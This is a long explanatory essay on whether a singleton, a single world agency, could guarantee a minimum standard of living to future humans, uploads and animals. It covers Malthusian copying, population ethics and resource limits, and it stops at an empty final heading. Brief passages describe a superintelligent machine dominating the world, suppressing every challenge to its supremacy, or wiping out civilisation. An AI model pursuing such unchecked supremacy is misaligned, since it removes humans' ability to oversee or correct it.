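# Whether a Singleton Could Guarantee a Minimum Standard of Living for All Future Beings

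## What a singleton is and what it is said to guarantee

A singleton is a single agency in charge of everything. It could guarantee every future being a decent minimum standard of living, but it might never exist, and if it did, it might not be kind.

Writers on the long-term future call a world with a single agency at the top a singleton. Some of them hold that only a singleton could protect future beings from the effects of competition. If many independent powers share the world and anyone with a computer can copy a mind as easily as a file, the powers that copy fastest and spend least on each mind will outgrow the others. This can go on until almost everyone has just enough to survive. A singleton could prevent this by limiting the copying, taking a share of the world's wealth and ensuring that each being receives enough to live decently. This report calls that minimum the floor, and the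 beings to whom the singleton promises it the covered beings.

### The definition and how much it takes in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He wrote that this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

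A singleton could use both powers to guarantee a minimum standard of living. Its power to tax and assign territory would let it fund the guarantee, and its power to put down every challenge would let it keep the guarantee in place when somebody eventually wants to undo it. But a singleton with both powers might not want to provide a minimum, and could spend the taxes on something else. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, includes a worse case, in which a singleton wipes out civilisation on coming to power. Bostrom himself thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

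He used the term very broadly. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Another example would be a human mind that had moved onto a computer, become superintelligent and come to dominate the world.

Two of the forms on Bostrom's list have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to accept the same basic values, and those values, together with everybody who holds them, make up the "agency". In the other, a moral code spreads because its followers benefit from joining. For example, the code might require followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough agents follow it and can watch each other well enough to catch cheats, the holdouts are better off joining, so they join too. Bostrom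 counted the result as a singleton if the code prescribes enough to steer world society towards common goals. A shared ban on murder would presumably not be enough. The entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives a similar test, which is that humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent.

A singleton is therefore a much broader idea than a world government, which Bostrom treated as one type among many. He also warned against picturing a vast bureaucracy that meddles in everything, since a superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise interfere so little that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. A minimum standard of living could be one of those conditions. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and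 those inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what the singleton does.

A world government can also fail to be a singleton. Bostrom's definition excludes a government that rules the whole Earth if there are a few independent colonies on Mars or an alien civilisation within reach. This matters for a minimum standard of living because the colonists could arm themselves, or copy minds without limit and keep them in misery, and the government of Earth would have no authority over them. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart for any causal contact. Since a singleton cannot guarantee anything to beings it can never affect, "all future beings" can mean at most all the beings within its reach.

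The breadth of this definition makes it harder to judge the claim that *only* a singleton could guarantee a minimum standard of living. If a common morality counts as a singleton whenever it works well enough, the claim is nearly true by definition. Even an anti-monopoly authority set up to stop any one power from gaining supremacy would count once it could defeat every rival. The claim is stronger and easier to test if "singleton" means an agency with a recognisable centre.

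### Where the term came from

Bostrom's note was published in 2006 in the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*, and he described it as a write-up of informal remarks from 2002. He was already using the term "singleton" in 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people with a strong interest in future technology. The economist Robin Hanson had invited 34 people, including Bostrom, to comment on the "singularity", the writer Vernor Vinge's idea of a coming upheaval caused by greater-than-human intelligence. An open debate followed on the list from 6 to 20 September 1998, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

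In *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition, so only physical nature and its own standards constrain its behaviour. He also stated a "singleton thesis", that a permanent singleton will form in the not-too-distant future, and mentioned a long and very unfinished paper on the subject.

The early definition rules out only outside rivals. A power without them might still lose control of what happens inside its borders, and Bostrom remarked in the same message that a singleton could choose to host a "tooth-and-claw" ecology internally. By 2005 he had added internal threats and control over the domain to the definition. A guaranteed minimum standard of living depends on these additions, because the beings it covers live inside the domain. The 2005 singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually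 form a singleton. Bostrom thought this more likely true than not, but the hypothesis no longer said that the singleton would be permanent, only that one would form, and it might or might not last.

On 22 November, in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition. He wrote that the idea did not imply a single mind and had more to do with global efficiency. A wasteful race to colonise space, for example, would be incompatible with it. He left open what goal the efficiency would serve, but suggested that it could be the freedom of humans and their successors to pursue their own aims without coercion. Peter McCluskey, another subscriber, thought "noncoercive world government" was the right name for this, and that the oddness of the phrase showed how hard it would be to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires at once. Bostrom replied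 on 29 November that if people existed as software, a singleton could arrange their world so that they had no physical means of harming or robbing one another. This is much stronger protection than a law enforced by police.

Hanson (1998) then suggested, on 8 December, that Bostrom was describing what economists call Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. An observer could describe such a world as optimising something, without having to describe it as a set of agents in conflict.

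If Hanson's translation is right, a singleton could solve every coordination problem and still leave most of its subjects destitute. A world of ten beings in which one owns everything is Pareto optimal if the owner wastes nothing and values everything it has, because any help for the other nine would make the owner worse off. Whether a singleton's subjects get a minimum standard of living therefore depends on its goals.

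### Minds, numbers and competition

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether copied from a brain or built from scratch. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* treats such minds as a prospect for the foreseeable future and allows that a few very limited ones might already exist. It also takes up the philosopher Derek Parfit's point that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but not hard in principle to imagine millions of times as many lives.

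An upload, which Hanson calls an "em", is a digital mind made by scanning a particular brain and emulating it. Programmers can move software to a new machine without understanding how the software works. Uploading rests on the hope that brains can be moved the same way, and that a faithful enough copy of the parts will act like the original person. People disagree about whether an upload would feel anything. A human worker takes about two decades to raise, but once one upload exists, making a second requires only the hardware and the time it takes to copy, and the copy starts out with all the skills of the first.

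Easy copying revives the economist Thomas Malthus's worry that population tends to outrun its food supply. A society is in a Malthusian condition when its population has grown until average income is close to subsistence, which for an upload would mean barely enough computing power and energy to keep running. Suppose a fixed stock of resources could keep 1,000 uploads at bare subsistence, and only ten exist, each with a hundred times what it needs. After seven doublings there would be 1,280 uploads, more than the resources could support. Growing wealth postpones the shortage only while it keeps pace with the copying.

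This could happen even if nobody wanted it, because of a coordination problem, a situation in which everyone would prefer one outcome but each, acting alone, has reason to do what brings about another. Every owner of uploads might prefer a world of fewer and richer minds, but an owner who stops copying loses ground to those who continue. The problem is worst in a multipolar world, which has several independent powers and none above them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture, which he says competitive pressure brought about without anyone choosing it.

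According to Bostrom, all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. He named four that may be unsolvable while there are many independent agencies at the top level: arms races, a space race that burns up the resources in space (which a model of Hanson's predicted in the absence of a singleton), extreme inequality after one state or group gains a decisive lead in technology, and evolution towards a dystopia. The last bears most directly on a minimum standard of living, because a singleton could change which traits are advantageous, so that beings who copy themselves without restraint no longer crowd out everybody else. The space race matters too, because a minimum standard would have to draw on the resources that such a race destroys. A minimum standard of living is not on Bostrom's list. A singleton could add one once it had these problems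 under control, but that addition needs a separate argument.

### Five conditions

The claim that a singleton could guarantee a minimum standard of living is about what an agency with enormous power would be able to do, not what will happen. Future beings can count on that minimum only if five things are true.

1. The floor can be defined. Somebody has to settle which beings it covers and what the singleton owes them, in terms exact enough to apply to a human, to an upload and to kinds of mind that nobody has thought of yet.
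2. Resources suffice. If *N* is the number of covered beings, *c* the average yearly cost of keeping one of them at the floor and *R* the resources that the singleton can spend on them in a year, then *N* × *c* must never exceed *R*.
3. A singleton forms.
4. It wants the floor. It has to be benevolent, meaning that it reliably gives weight to the welfare of every covered being and not only to founders, rulers or citizens. A bad singleton would take the whole civilisation down with it.
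5. It can enforce the floor for as long as there are beings to protect, which may be a very long time and across very large distances.

The first two conditions would apply to anyone who tried to provide a floor, including an alliance of independent states. The other three are about the singleton itself. Anyone who assumes all three has little left to prove, since an agency that exists, wants a floor and can enforce it forever will provide one if it has a workable definition and enough resources.

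All five conditions must hold together, which is demanding even on optimistic estimates. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. They are surely not independent. For instance, a singleton that wanted a floor would work to keep births within its resources, and one that came to power by conquest might be less likely to want a floor at all. The true probability could be well above or well below one in three, depending on how the conditions affect one another.

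## Deciding who is covered and what the minimum is

A promise of a minimum has the form "every being of kind *K* will always have at least the amount *L* of the good *G*". Philosophers disagree about what *K*, *L* and *G* should each be, and some of their answers make the promise impossible to keep, however powerful the singleton is.

### Income, computation or welfare

Governments usually set minimums in money, which is easy to count and lets people choose what to buy, but the same sum gives different beings very different standards of living. The economist Amartya Sen argued in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?" that a disabled person may need more than others to do the same things. The gaps would be far wider among digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds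 for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

A singleton could instead guarantee the energy and computing power that a digital mind consumes, but differences in how fast minds run complicate this. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a mind that runs twice as fast has the same experiences in half the time.

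Suppose two digital minds, Slow and Quick, are alike except that Slow runs at human speed and Quick runs a thousand times faster, using roughly a thousand times as much computation. If each receives a year's supply of computation for a human-speed mind, Slow lives normally. Quick uses up its ration in under nine hours and then has to stop until the next year, unless it slows down to Slow's pace. Slowing down gives it as much life as Slow, but it can't keep up with its friends and colleagues if they are fast too.

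Money has the same problem. Suppose somebody else pays for the hardware, and the singleton gives each mind $12,000 a year, in monthly instalments, for everything else. Slow has $12,000 for each year it experiences, while Quick has $12 and waits 83 subjective years between payments.

Speeds of this kind are common in writing about uploads. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes an upload with a body seven millimetres tall that moves about 260 times faster than a human and consumes 16 watts. If a singleton paid such minds by the subjective year, Quick's claim would be a thousand times as large as Slow's, and anyone could enlarge their claim by moving to faster hardware. The minimum probably has to specify a speed as well as an amount, and anyone who wants to run faster would pay the difference.

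A singleton could instead guarantee welfare directly and let the resources vary, but it would then need a definition of welfare. If welfare means getting what one wants, the singleton could meet its obligations by creating minds that want almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and a mind that wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once.

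Preferences are also hard to compare between minds. In the standard theory of choice, if a utility function *u* describes someone's preferences, so does *a* × *u* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. A rule that nobody's utility may fall below 10 therefore means nothing until someone sets a common scale. Some ways of setting the scale give every agent equal weight, and Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a complex mind. A singleton that measured pleasure instead would have to know what each mind feels. A list of objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship, is easier to check from outside, but the usual lists were designed for humans.

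Unlike a resource floor, a welfare floor protects minds whose design makes them miserable. Extra energy would only let such a mind suffer for longer. Bostrom and Shulman want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives, whether because of bad treatment or their own constitution. A workable floor might combine the two approaches by giving each kind of mind the resources it normally needs for an adequate life and banning the creation of minds for which no amount would be enough.

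### Super-beneficiaries and the basic income

Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They wanted a less insulting name than the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster". He objected in 1974 that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to a creature that gained more from each sacrifice than its victims lost.

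A digital mind might be a super-beneficiary in many ways. For example, it might need few resources, think fast, or not tire of pleasures through boredom as humans do. None of these traits requires a higher moral status. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-patient" for a being whose interests count for more than equally strong human interests, and they acknowledge that the possibility of such beings is controversial.

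A single super-beneficiary doesn't threaten a minimum standard of living, because keeping it at the minimum takes very few resources. A great many of them can, if everyone receives the same payment. Suppose a singleton can spend 1,000 units of resources a year, a human needs 10 units to live, and a digital mind needs 0.1. If there are only fifty humans, an equal basic income gives each of them 20 units, twice what they need. If 4,950 digital minds are added, the equal income drops to 0.2 units, which is still twice what a digital mind needs but only a fiftieth of what a human needs, so all the humans starve.

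Payment according to need would have saved them. The humans would need 500 units and the digital minds 495, which together just fits the budget. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a similar example in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). If ten people need five units each to survive and there are only forty units, everybody dies if each gets four, but unequal shares could save eight.

But allocating by need no longer works once there isn't enough for everyone. If the number of digital minds doubles to 9,900, meeting everyone's needs would take 1,490 units, which is more than there is. The 500 units that keep fifty humans alive could keep 5,000 digital minds alive, so keeping as many beings alive as possible would mean abandoning the humans first. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that avoiding this takes some combination of favouring humans over minds with equal status and greater need, and restricting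 digital reproduction.

They are wary of favouring humans, and ask whether doing so would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They suggest testing any arrangement against the principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A second principle extends this to beings that came into existence in different ways. Neither principle requires identical treatment. A singleton could pay a human a hundred times as much as an upload because the human costs a hundred times as much to keep, but it would struggle to justify letting the upload die in a shortage merely because it is an upload.

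It also matters whether the minimum applies to each copy or to each family of copies. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson debated the bioethicist James Hughes, who supported a guaranteed basic income, and asked who the "deserving poor" would be. The uploads with the most copies would be the poorest individually, but their families would be the richest, because they had managed to make so many copies. Humans would have much higher incomes than uploads, yet many would be poor relative to what a human needs to survive.

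Hughes proposes taking from the wealthy and giving to the majority, but he does not specify which of these counts to use. Guaranteeing a minimum to each clan would take far fewer resources than guaranteeing one to each copy, but a clan could then divide its minimum among a million copies and leave each with almost nothing. If each copy has experiences of its own, the minimum has to be guaranteed to each copy.

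### Survival, a life worth living or a good life

The lowest minimum would be bare survival. On average, guaranteeing it would add little to what competition already provides, since beings in the Malthusian condition have about enough to survive. It would help those who fall below the average, and a digital economy could have many of them. Shulman and Bostrom warn that commercial pressure could lead owners to erase "obsolete" minds very often and run newer ones on the same hardware. A psychologically mature mind could then be facing death when it is only a few weeks old.

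A guarantee of survival is also ambiguous for software minds. A singleton could save a mind to storage, never run it again and claim that the mind had survived, so the guarantee would have to include running time.

A higher floor would give everyone a life worth living, one that is better for whoever lives it than no life at all. Hanson used this standard in 1994 to predict how far wages would fall. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is willing to be copied as long as the copy would find its life worth living. If even a few uploads reason this way and nobody stops them, they keep making copies until contract lawyers' wages fall to roughly the lowest that any of them will accept.

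The upload that accepts the least therefore sets the standard for everyone in its trade. If the singleton lets each mind judge whether its own life is worth living, selection will fill the world with minds that consider almost any life worth living. Bostrom and Shulman see this danger. They want AIs that can evaluate their own creation to be likely to approve of it, but also want to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve.

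The most generous floor would guarantee enough for a good life. Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters in distribution is whether everyone has enough. Frankfurt, who gave the classic defence of this view, argued that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more than others. Roger Crisp set a very high threshold in "Equality, Priority, and Compassion" (2003), suggesting that eighty years of high-quality life on this planet might be enough for any being. This standard also depends on whether the years are subjective or calendar years, because Quick would live eighty subjective years in about 29 days.

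Critics call any exact threshold arbitrary because they see no reason why a small gain that lifts someone just over the line should matter so much more than the same gain to someone just above it. They also object that a policy of getting as many as possible over the line would help those just below it and neglect the worst off, who need the most resources to reach it. A guarantee avoids this second objection while it holds, because nobody is left below the line, but the objection returns when resources run short. A supporter of a guaranteed minimum need not be a sufficientarian and can still object to vast inequality above it.

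Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest an even higher minimum, that everybody should have access to "at least a fantastically good life". They find it plausible, though less so, that everybody should also have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no aliens have a claim to them. The shares of the roughly eight billion people alive now would add up to less than a hundred-thousandth of the total. If the singleton promised the same share to everyone who will ever be born, the first quadrillion people would use up all the resources.

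### Who "all" includes

The quadrillionth share works for one meaning of "everybody" and fails for another. The same is true of any floor.

| Who "all future beings" covers | Could a singleton keep the promise? |
|---|---|
| People alive when the singleton forms | Yes, with enough resources, but most future beings would get nothing |
| Everyone born later, with births kept within resources | Yes, in principle |
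| Everyone born later, with no limit on births | No, because any fixed cost per being exceeds a finite budget once there are enough of them |
| Every conscious being in the universe | No, because some may live where nothing the singleton does can ever affect them |
| Every being that could possibly exist | No, because the possibilities are endless and most of them will never exist to receive anything |

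The singleton may be unable to keep its promise to distant civilisations, even if it eventually reaches them. Their members may have lived in misery for a million years before it arrives, and it cannot undo that. At most, it can promise them a minimum standard of living from the time of contact.

The dead are similarly beyond rescue, though Bostrom and Shulman think it very plausible that past generations deserve some consideration, perhaps more than 1% of humanity's allocation. They reason that the living might still benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes or building more or less accurate replicas of them. This would benefit the dead, or the replicas, but it would not raise anyone's past life to the minimum.

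A singleton might also not know whether millions of digital minds feel anything. Bostrom and Shulman believe that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that some AIs with very different designs could be too. They add that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that even extremely simple systems are conscious to some degree. If a singleton covered every system with any chance of consciousness, it might have to guarantee a minimum even to devices as simple as thermostats, but waiting for proof might exclude billions of minds in severe suffering.

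One compromise is to scale support to the probability that a mind is conscious, so that a mind with a 50% chance receives half the minimum. This makes sense for dividing a budget but not for guaranteeing a minimum, because a mind that is in fact conscious would get only half of what it needs, and the singleton would have broken its promise. The singleton would do better to give the full minimum to any mind above some chosen probability and restrict the creation of minds whose consciousness is in doubt.

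Many animals have a stronger case for being covered than any machine whose consciousness is in doubt. Bostrom and Shulman consider dogs, pigs, monkeys and crows more likely than not to be conscious. The philosopher David Pearce goes much further than most advocates of animal welfare. In *Conservation Biology versus Compassionate Biology*, he proposes famine relief and healthcare for wild animals, "reprogrammed" predators and eventually "a pan-species analogue of the welfare state".

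Pearce estimated the cost of a first step in *A Welfare State For Elephants?*, an essay published by BLTC. He put lifelong care for all free-living African elephants, then about 500,000, at two to three billion dollars a year, or around $5,000 each. Most would need far less. Tracking, vaccination, genome sequencing and contraception would cost a few hundred dollars per elephant at most, and much of that only once. The money would also pay for food during droughts, care for orphaned calves and false teeth for old elephants, which starve when their last set of molars wears out, usually in their late fifties. Pearce admits that these figures are rough estimates.

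Even this welfare state for elephants needs birth control, because hunger normally limits their numbers. In favourable conditions an elephant population grows by 4–5% a year, which doubles it in 14 to 18 years. Elephants are the easy case, because they eat plants and adults have almost no natural predators except humans. Guaranteeing a minimum for both zebras and lions is harder, since a zebra's minimum would presumably include not being eaten alive, but lions need to eat. Pearce proposes changing the lions, which he thinks is probably a century or more away. He ultimately wants to secure the well-being of all sentience in our forward light-cone, the region that a signal sent from here could ever reach.

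Sandler and Palmer (2025) observe in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering* that traditional conservation has historically focused on species, ecological communities and processes rather than individual animals. A species can flourish while most of its members die young. A singleton that promised wild animals a minimum standard of living would instead have to care about each animal, and might have to reshape or shut down entire ecosystems to do so.

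### Lives that the floor would rule out

Combining a minimum standard of living with limits on births prevents some lives that would have been poor but worth living. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a loss, and the question is one of the central disputes in population ethics, which studies how many beings there should be and how well off they should be.

Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of welfare. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit showed that, on this view, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger possible population with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal, because so many small amounts of welfare add up to more. He called this the repugnant conclusion, and most people find it hard to accept.

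A total utilitarian need not oppose a floor. Suppose a singleton has 1,600 units of resources to share equally, and every being needs at least one unit to survive. If each being gets *r* units, there is room for 1,600/*r* beings. In the last column of the table below, each being's welfare is the square root of *r*, so a life at bare subsistence is worth 1. The column before it subtracts 1 from the welfare of every life, so a subsistence life is worth nothing to the being who lives it.

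| Units per being | Number of beings | Total welfare if a subsistence life is worth 0 | Total welfare if a subsistence life is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 16 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

If subsistence lives are worth nothing, the total utilitarian should welcome a floor of 4 units, and would prefer even a floor of 16 to no floor. If they are worth 1, a floor of 4 units halves the total value and a floor of 16 cuts it by three quarters. The square root is only an illustration, and other curves would change the best floor. But the total utilitarian's verdict depends heavily on how good life at subsistence is, and Hanson's defence of poor and numerous lives is relevant to that question.

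Hanson says he is mainly forecasting what uploads would do, not recommending it, but he thinks people dismiss such lives too quickly. A critique of his book *The Age of Em* on the economics site Econlib (2016) quotes him pointing out that near-subsistence wages in effect applied to almost all animals that ever lived, almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and a billion humans today. Anyone who calls subsistence lives worthless has to say the same of most of our ancestors. Poor uploads might also be more comfortable than poor humans. They need not get sick or go cold, and Hanson (1994) thought billions of them could live in a single high-rise with plenty of room, given enough power and cooling.

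His other argument is about who would lose out under the floor. He told Hughes that the only way to keep upload wages far above the cost of making an upload is to prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing, and that those uploads would be the poorest of all in dollar terms.

The *Econlib* critic thinks that Hanson's attempts to reassure readers consistently backfire, and his historical comparison is weaker than it looks. Most past lives were poor, but that doesn't show that they were good, and someone can be glad that their ancestors existed while wanting something better for their descendants. An upload's eagerness to live doesn't show that its life is good either. Hanson predicts that competition will select minds that value life even when it is hard, so they would be eager to live whether or not their lives were pleasant.

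The argument about uploads who never exist depends on treating them as victims, which many philosophers reject. Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On this "person-affecting" view, not copying an upload makes nobody poor, so limiting births to pay for a minimum standard of living wrongs no one. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject a strict version of this view because it would also imply that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

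The difficulty behind this is what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Some choices affect who will exist as well as how well off they will be. Suppose the singleton decides against a floor, and someone then creates an upload that lives at bare subsistence, with a life just worth living. The upload can't complain that a floor would have made it better off, because with a floor nobody would have created it. It is therefore hard to say whom the singleton wronged.

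One reply is that a choice can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. Another is that whoever exists has a right to a decent minimum, even if they could not have existed on better terms. The puzzle applies only to the limit on births, because giving more resources to an upload that already exists makes that same upload better off. Copying may also weaken the problem. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If it is the same person, that person would also have existed had the minimum been enforced, and could complain that resources were divided among so many copies.

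Total utilitarians also have to decide what to do about misery. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that the repugnant conclusion matters less than the "very repugnant" one. The latter is roughly the claim that enough lives barely worth living can compensate for any number of hellish lives. A floor that held would prevent this trade, because nobody would have a hellish life. Someone could accept a huge population of modest lives and still insist on a floor just high enough to exclude the terrible ones.

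Critical-level utilitarians would welcome a much higher floor. They subtract a fixed amount from each life before adding up the total, so a life adds value only if it is better than that level. Subtracting 1 turns the last column of the table into the one before it, and the floor of 4 units is then best even though subsistence lives are worth living. A drawback of this view is that it counts creating a modestly happy being as bad. David Benatar would consider no floor high enough, because he holds that it would be better if there were no more people or conscious life at all, as Mogensen reports in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

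Shulman and Bostrom propose handling such disagreements through compromise. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, a total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and humans could still be extremely rich because the total would be so large. A floor for humans would therefore need only a tiny share of resources, but a floor for digital minds would govern how the other 99.99% is used. A total utilitarian who shares Hanson's view of subsistence lives could lose most of what they hoped for under that floor.

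## Matching the number of beings to the resources

If nobody limits the number of beings, the resources needed to give each of them a reasonable minimum standard of living can outgrow the wealth of any civilisation, however rich.

### Why a guaranteed income goes bankrupt

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom starts from the fact that average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for a long time, which is why incomes are now so high. Population has grown more slowly partly because most people want far fewer children than they could have, and partly because human reproduction is slow.

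Copying removes the biological limit on reproduction, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. He concludes that if a welfare programme guaranteed uploads a minimum income and let them reproduce without limit, it would quickly go bankrupt, even with very fast economic growth. Without a guaranteed income or a limit on reproduction, uploads would fall into the Malthusian condition.

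Suppose the economy doubles every month and the number of uploads doubles every week. After a year, the economy is about 4,000 times as large, but there are 2<sup>52</sup> times as many uploads, so income per upload has fallen by a factor of about a trillion.

Copies could never multiply without limit, because each one needs hardware to run on. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that uploads could multiply only as fast as factories could build new brains and bodies for them. But this limit doesn't guarantee a minimum standard of living. If a decent life costs four times as much as merely running a mind, the economy can run four times as many minds as it can support at that standard, and copying won't stop by itself at the lower number.

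A guarantee can make this worse. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that if every new being draws on a common pool, selection favours whoever reproduces most, and the population grows until resources limit it. One participant in the group observed that people who dislike the repugnant conclusion could bring it about by continually redistributing wealth away from groups that restrict their own fertility.

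### Expansion into space

Another participant asked whether humans could avoid the Malthusian trap by spreading through the universe faster than their numbers grew. They could for a while, but not forever, for mathematical reasons.

If colonists leave in every direction at the speed of light, then after *t* years they have reached everything in a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. The volume of the sphere, and roughly the resources in it, grow as *t*³. This is polynomial growth, and its percentage rate slows down over time. A population that grows at a constant rate *g* is exponential. In symbols:

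*R*(*t*) = *b* × *t*³

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e<sup>*gt*</sup>

*R*(*t*) / *N*(*t*) = (*b* / *N*₀) × *t*³ × e<sup>−*gt*</sup>

Here *R* is the flow of resources, *N* the number of beings, *N*₀ their number at the start, and *b* a constant that depends on how rich space is in resources. For any positive *g*, resources per being tend to zero, and a larger *b* only delays this.

The decline may take a long time to start. In this formula, resources per head rise until *t* = 3/*g*, which is 300 years if the population grows by 1% a year. During that time, a civilisation could conclude that expansion had solved the problem. After 3,000 years, resources per head would be about two billionths of their peak.

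If the minimum standard of living requires *w* resources per being per year, the singleton can guarantee it only while *N*(*t*) ≤ *R*(*t*)/*w*, where *N*(*t*) is the population and *R*(*t*) is the resources available per year. A population at this limit can still grow, but only as fast as resources do. If *R*(*t*) is proportional to *t*³, that rate is 3/*t*, or 1% a year in year 300 and 0.1% in year 3,000.

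Even polynomial growth eventually ends, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and carrying distant galaxies out of reach. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts the furthest a traveller leaving today at light speed could ever get at about 16.6 billion light years, measured in present-day distances. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already too far away for us ever to see them as they are today. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars, so a singleton based here could hope to use roughly that many at most.

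### Ten billion beings and the Sun

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. Suppose there are ten billion beings and the guaranteed minimum is 100 watts each, which is roughly what a human body uses at rest. Together they need 10<sup>12</sup> watts, so their number can grow by a factor of 3.8 × 10<sup>14</sup>, or a little over 48 doublings, before they need the Sun's entire output. The table shows how long it would take them to reach this limit, and how much longer they would have with more stars like the Sun.

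| Stars available | Time to the limit if the population doubles every year | Time to the limit at 1% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun alone | 48 years | 3,400 years |
| A hundred billion | 85 years | 5,900 years |
| 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 119 years | 8,300 years |

Compared with one star, a hundred billion stars, about as many as a large galaxy has, would support only 37 more doublings of the population, and all the stars anyone could ever reach would support 71.

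The lower rows are calculated as if the energy of every star were available immediately, which is far too generous. Only about two thousand stars lie within 50 light years of the Sun, and most are much dimmer. If the population doubled every year, then by about year 60 it would outgrow everything that colonists travelling at light speed had reached.

More efficient minds would only delay reaching the resource limit. If engineers cut the power needed to give each being the minimum standard of living from 100 watts to a tenth of a watt, the population could double ten more times before reaching the limit, which would take about 700 years at 1% growth.

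### Falling birth rates

Malthus's prediction has been wrong for two centuries. Living conditions have improved without population control, and people in many rich countries now have too few children to replace themselves. The Econlib critic of *The Age of Em* calls the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans, although he accepts that it fits minds that people can copy like software. If comfortable people choose small families, a guaranteed minimum standard of living might keep the birth rate down without further rules.

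Bostrom replies that humans are in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that our desires evolved for conditions that no longer exist. For example, hardly any men want to donate to as many sperm banks as they can, though this would maximize their number of offspring. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, natural selection would favour people who want children for their own sake or have a strong aversion to birth control. Culture might change in the same direction much faster. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a religious community in which the average woman had nine children. Hanson makes a similar argument and calls the falling populations of Europe a "temporary aberration".

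A group of 10,000 people who kept up that birth rate, and lost no children to early death or to the outside world, would multiply by 4.5 every generation. It would pass ten billion in a little over nine generations, or less than 300 years. But Bostrom's figure comes from a study published in 1953, and Hutterite families have become much smaller since. A culture of large families can change before it makes up most of the population, so the argument from evolution is less certain for humans than this arithmetic implies. Hanson admits that selection on human values is slow, and thinks economic growth should soon exceed the fastest rate at which ordinary humans can reproduce. A singleton that covered only biological humans could probably provide a minimum standard of living for centuries without limiting births.

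The reply is much stronger for uploads, because those most eager to copy themselves, together with their copies, soon make up most of the population. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 uploads never copy themselves, while the remaining one and all its copies each make a new copy every month. After ten months there are 1,024 versions of that upload, more than all the others combined. They all want to keep copying, because copies inherit their original's values far more reliably than children inherit their parents'.

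For the next few decades, the number of digital minds may depend more on what customers want than on what the minds want. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his 95% range covers several orders of magnitude. He counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and an ability to learn, and leaves open whether they feel anything, so many of them might not qualify for a guaranteed minimum standard of living.

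In Shiller's median case, most digital minds are consumer products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. Their number depends largely on the size of the human population, which may keep it from growing without limit. He also describes less likely scenarios with far more digital minds, mainly replacements for office workers and participants in simulations, whose numbers need not follow the human population. He doubts that computing power will be a hard limit in either case, so demand is the main limit on their number, and it could change quickly. Even so, the world could provide a minimum standard of living for the first few billion, since ten billion minds at 100 watts each would use a little over a quarter of the electricity it now generates.

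### Why wages would not pay for the floor

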